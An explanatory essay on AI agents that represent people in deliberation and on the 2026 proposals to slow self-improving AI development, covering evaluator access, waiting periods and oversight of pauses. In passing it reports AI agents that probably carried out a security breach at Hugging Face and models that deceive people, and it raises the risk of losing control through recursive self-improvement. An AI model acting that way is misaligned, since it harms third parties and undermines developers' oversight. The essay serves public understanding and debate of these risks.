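The simplest AI representative would predict what people would approve from their past preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that such a system isn't accountable and assumes that people's preferences never change. They would rather record people's values and the reasons behind them, and have the AI apply these to new situations. In one method, participants judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and a computer combines their judgments. When researchers used this method to decide how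 ChatGPT should respond to a girl facing a personal choice, 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging, but people might be less likely to accept a decision about their homes that an AI had made before they heard about it.

The case for AI representatives is that most people have no say in most decisions because they don't have the time. Politicians also vote on many questions they never discussed with their constituents. An AI representative that knew each person's values could be an improvement, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

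How much the mistakes matter depends on whether they favour one side. Revel and Pénigaud report that Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, predicts how people would vote on opinions they haven't seen with 75 to 80% accuracy. If a share s of people support a proposal, and an AI predicts supporters and opponents equally well, with accuracy a, then:

predicted support = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a)

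If 60% of people support a proposal and an AI predicts supporters' and opponents' views with 80% accuracy, predicted support is 56% and the proposal rightly passes. If the AI instead predicts every opponent correctly but mistakes one supporter in five for an opponent, its accuracy rises to 88%, but predicted support falls to 48% and the proposal fails. A more accurate AI can therefore get the result wrong when a less accurate one gets it right.

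Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public platform where such shared errors could occur. Each user's AI agent interviews the user, keeps notes, and can then join deliberations on its own, writing opinions and ranking possible group statements. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

Opinions that agents wrote only from their notes about users were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's leanings were replacing the users' views. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but longer notes about the user also failed to make the opinions more distinctive.

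Users are "on the loop", meaning they can correct anything their agent writes. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 revised an opinion, even though weekly emails pointed out possible misrepresentations. Some of the others were presumably satisfied, but some may never have looked. Checking takes longer the more an agent does, and correcting its notes changes only what it writes in future. Signing up for an agent is therefore weak evidence that someone consents to a particular opinion written in their name.

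It is also unclear who would answer for a bad decision. Voters can remove a politician, but an AI representative has no career to lose, and the public may not know who chose the model and wrote its instructions. Edelman and colleagues want these systems to give reasons that others can audit. That would help people find errors, but an audit comes too late for people whose homes have already been demolished. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summaries of public opinion guide decisions, but would not make them binding.

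People may also be less willing to accept a result if they had no part in reaching it. Low and colleagues leave open whether AI representatives can change the minds of the people they represent. If they can't, a hundred AI representatives could agree on a policy in a minute and the people they represent would still be as divided as before.

AI representatives might be safer if they could delay a decision but not make it. For the construction project, they could hold up the permits until the residents had time to meet and decide. A mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken demolition, and the residents could lift it themselves. Overcautious representatives might hold up even hospitals and housing that most people want, so legislators would have to limit how long delays could last and how often representatives could impose them.

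## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

AI tools can speed up some parts of deliberation, but people still need time to read, argue and change their minds. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for doing so.

### Why AI could outrun human institutions

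Both proposals respond to the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, each generation would help build the next, which would then do the same job faster. In the full form of the process, an AI would design and train its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

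In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade. To show what this would mean, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, while people think at their normal speed. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

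MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human institutions to speed up much less than technology. They argue that governments will face some important decisions before AI could help with them. Amodei makes the same point about slow political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

Some technologies would also advance more slowly. If a new drug still needs years of trials, regulators will have years to think about it, even if an AI designed it quickly. The argument is strongest for software, including AI itself, because a company can start using a new program within days.

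### Whether AI research has already sped up

Until November 2026, outsiders could reasonably doubt that AI was accelerating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accusing the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

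METR, whose time horizon metric measures AI progress by task length, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

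METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If AI capabilities in every area improved at twice the earlier pace, legislators who spent 39 months on a law, as the EU did with the AI Act, would face as much change in that time as 78 months used to bring.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

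Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about the tasks they had in mind, the company would speed up much less. For example, if AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's report makes it hard to deny that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic to some degree, but one company's results over one year can't show that the acceleration will last. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Progress is also getting harder to check from outside, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment of public models by METR researchers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,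 2026).

### What the employees asked for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), its central request was for the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter had 1,224 signatures the next day and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for the company Safe Superintelligence.

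The letter's signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This allowed people who disagreed about the present danger to sign the same letter.

It also makes sense to start early on the tools governments would need to check that rival companies and countries had really slowed down. Inventing and negotiating them could take years, so if the work began only after everyone agreed on the danger, it might finish too late. American stock exchanges similarly had to design their trading halts before the next crash.

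### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was a security breach in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents had probably carried it out. Amodei's plan has three steps:

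1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

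Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

He thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He saw little point in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can now study those problems directly.

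### What people would do with the extra time

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) lists Amodei's main uses for the time gained by slowing development. Companies would run their operations more carefully, test models for longer, work on giving them human values, and study what happens inside them. This work would produce facts that an informed decision needs, but most of them would go first to the companies, which isn't enough for the public to make that decision.

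| Element of an informed decision | What extra time could add | What else people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the question | Wider public discussion of AI that builds AI | Prompt news of incidents and unreleased models |
| Gathering the facts | Longer tests and more safety research | Access to evidence that companies keep private |
| Seeing the options | Draft laws and ways to verify a slowdown | Estimates of what each option would cost |
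| Hearing the objections | Hearings, citizens' assemblies and elections | Someone with a duty to respond |

Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation is surely good. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, objects that Amodei never says who he would explain researchers' findings to. Ball quotes Amodei's admission that even in reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

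A year or two is enough time for some kinds of public decision. Ireland held its abortion referendum 18 months after its citizens' assembly first met to discuss the issue. The EU's AI Act took more than twice as long to go from proposal to entry into force. Amodei points out that laws take time, which is why he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

### How much time a waiting period would add

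On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with more specific proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks before they start training or using a new frontier model, as well as before they release it.
- A government body, or someone it approves, tests the models and audits the company.
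- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- Officials can block the training or use of a model whose safety and security measures are too weak for its capabilities.

Anthropic is trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days, meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it contributes to its successor. The company can still use the model for safety and security research during that time.

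A simple calculation shows how much such a wait could matter. If developing each generation takes T days, and a company makes no progress during a wait of W days, then:

new pace / old pace = T / (T + W)

Suppose a generation of models takes 60 days to develop. A 14-day wait cuts the pace to 81% of what it was, and a 75-day wait cuts it to 44%. The wait would have to be as long as the development time to undo a doubling of the pace. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

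The wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If AI could build its successor in a single day, a 75-day wait would still limit AI to fewer than five generations a year. But companies might make each generation a bigger improvement, or argue that a particular model doesn't count as a frontier advance.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of AI might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two".

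Häggström doesn't think even a considerable slowdown would be enough. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's waiting period could lengthen over time.

### The case against slowing down

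President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). If being first gives a country a lasting advantage, even a short delay could be very damaging. Trump also thinks the technology is "almost completely good" and opposes rules that would "control or stifle" it, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we have to watch it".

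Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's call, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it would probably lose money in a slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models. If each company delays the models it has safety concerns about, companies don't have to negotiate a common speed. But a company that delays alone falls behind its rivals, so it may settle for a shorter delay than it thinks safe.

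Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each gains by racing if the others slow down and falls behind if it slows down alone. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

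A law that applied to every American company would help with this problem, but it wouldn't bind China. Amodei would keep restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China to prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. Those restrictions make a deal with China harder. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

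Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Withholding them would give society time to prepare for misuse, but it would do little about AI that builds AI, because Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it hadn't released.

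A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown delays cures that would have saved a million lives. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, lowering its chance by more than 1 in 8,000 would make the delay worthwhile on a simple count of expected lives. If the disaster would kill ten million, its chance would have to fall by more than ten percentage points.

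People who agree on the value of a cure can still disagree about slowing AI development because they expect different disasters. The calculation also assumes that a delay in AI research delays medicine by the same amount. A company could offset some of that delay by using its existing models for medical research during the slowdown.

Others suspect the companies' motives. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says it would be convenient for Anthropic if its competitors paused while it has billions of dollars coming in, since that revenue would continue during a pause. This is a good reason to check Anthropic's public claims, but the danger could still be real.

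### Who can check a slowdown

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. According to Lotz, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

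The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay happened. The public never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. In an October share prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The blogger therefore believes that something was postponed, but notes that Anthropic alone chose the dates.

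Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem, because they could see whether a training run had begun. They would find the waiting period harder to enforce, because a tool for testing whether a model writes safe code might also help researchers train a model that codes better. Anthropic currently decides whether such work counts as safety or capabilities research.

The evaluators also need real access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), praises the commitment but thinks companies are giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

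METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, shows why this matters. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, in which case publishing some of the facts the public needs to judge the pace could also increase it. A government agency could examine those facts in private, but the public would then have to trust the agency.

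### Who decides to resume

The companies themselves decided when to begin and end the pauses of 2026. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei said on X in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. OpenAI paused training after the July breach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

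The companies knew far more about their models than anyone else did, so their decisions may have been better informed than a legislature's. But the decisions weren't collective beyond the companies themselves. People outside didn't see most of the evidence and often learned of a pause only after it had begun. The companies also had a financial interest in resuming.

Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining further if its safety and security work isn't ready in January, but it hasn't given outsiders a vote on what counts as ready. Amodei's proposed law would change this by letting officials block a training run or extend a waiting period. Those officials would need enough expertise to judge the evidence and enough independence to refuse a company that many investors want to succeed.

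Legislators would also need some idea of what would justify resuming training. If a law says only that training may resume when it is "safe", people will start arguing about what that means while an expensive computing centre stands idle. Legislators could decide beforehand which tests a model must pass and who can change those tests. They couldn't foresee every danger, so someone would still need the power to extend the pause.

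### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China made a start on Amodei's third step in September, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. The channel could give each side more time to respond in an emergency by letting it learn of an incident sooner, but it doesn't slow development.

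In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month, he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Without a written text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers or how much time people would have to make them.

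In the United States, the Trump administration chose to cooperate with the companies rather than regulate them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance presented this as the administration's preference when it announced a voluntary accord on 29 September. In October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had then formed a "Super Intelligence Force".

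Some members of Congress want to go much further. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying that this "can't wait until 2027".

On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, so training could begin before its committee has met.
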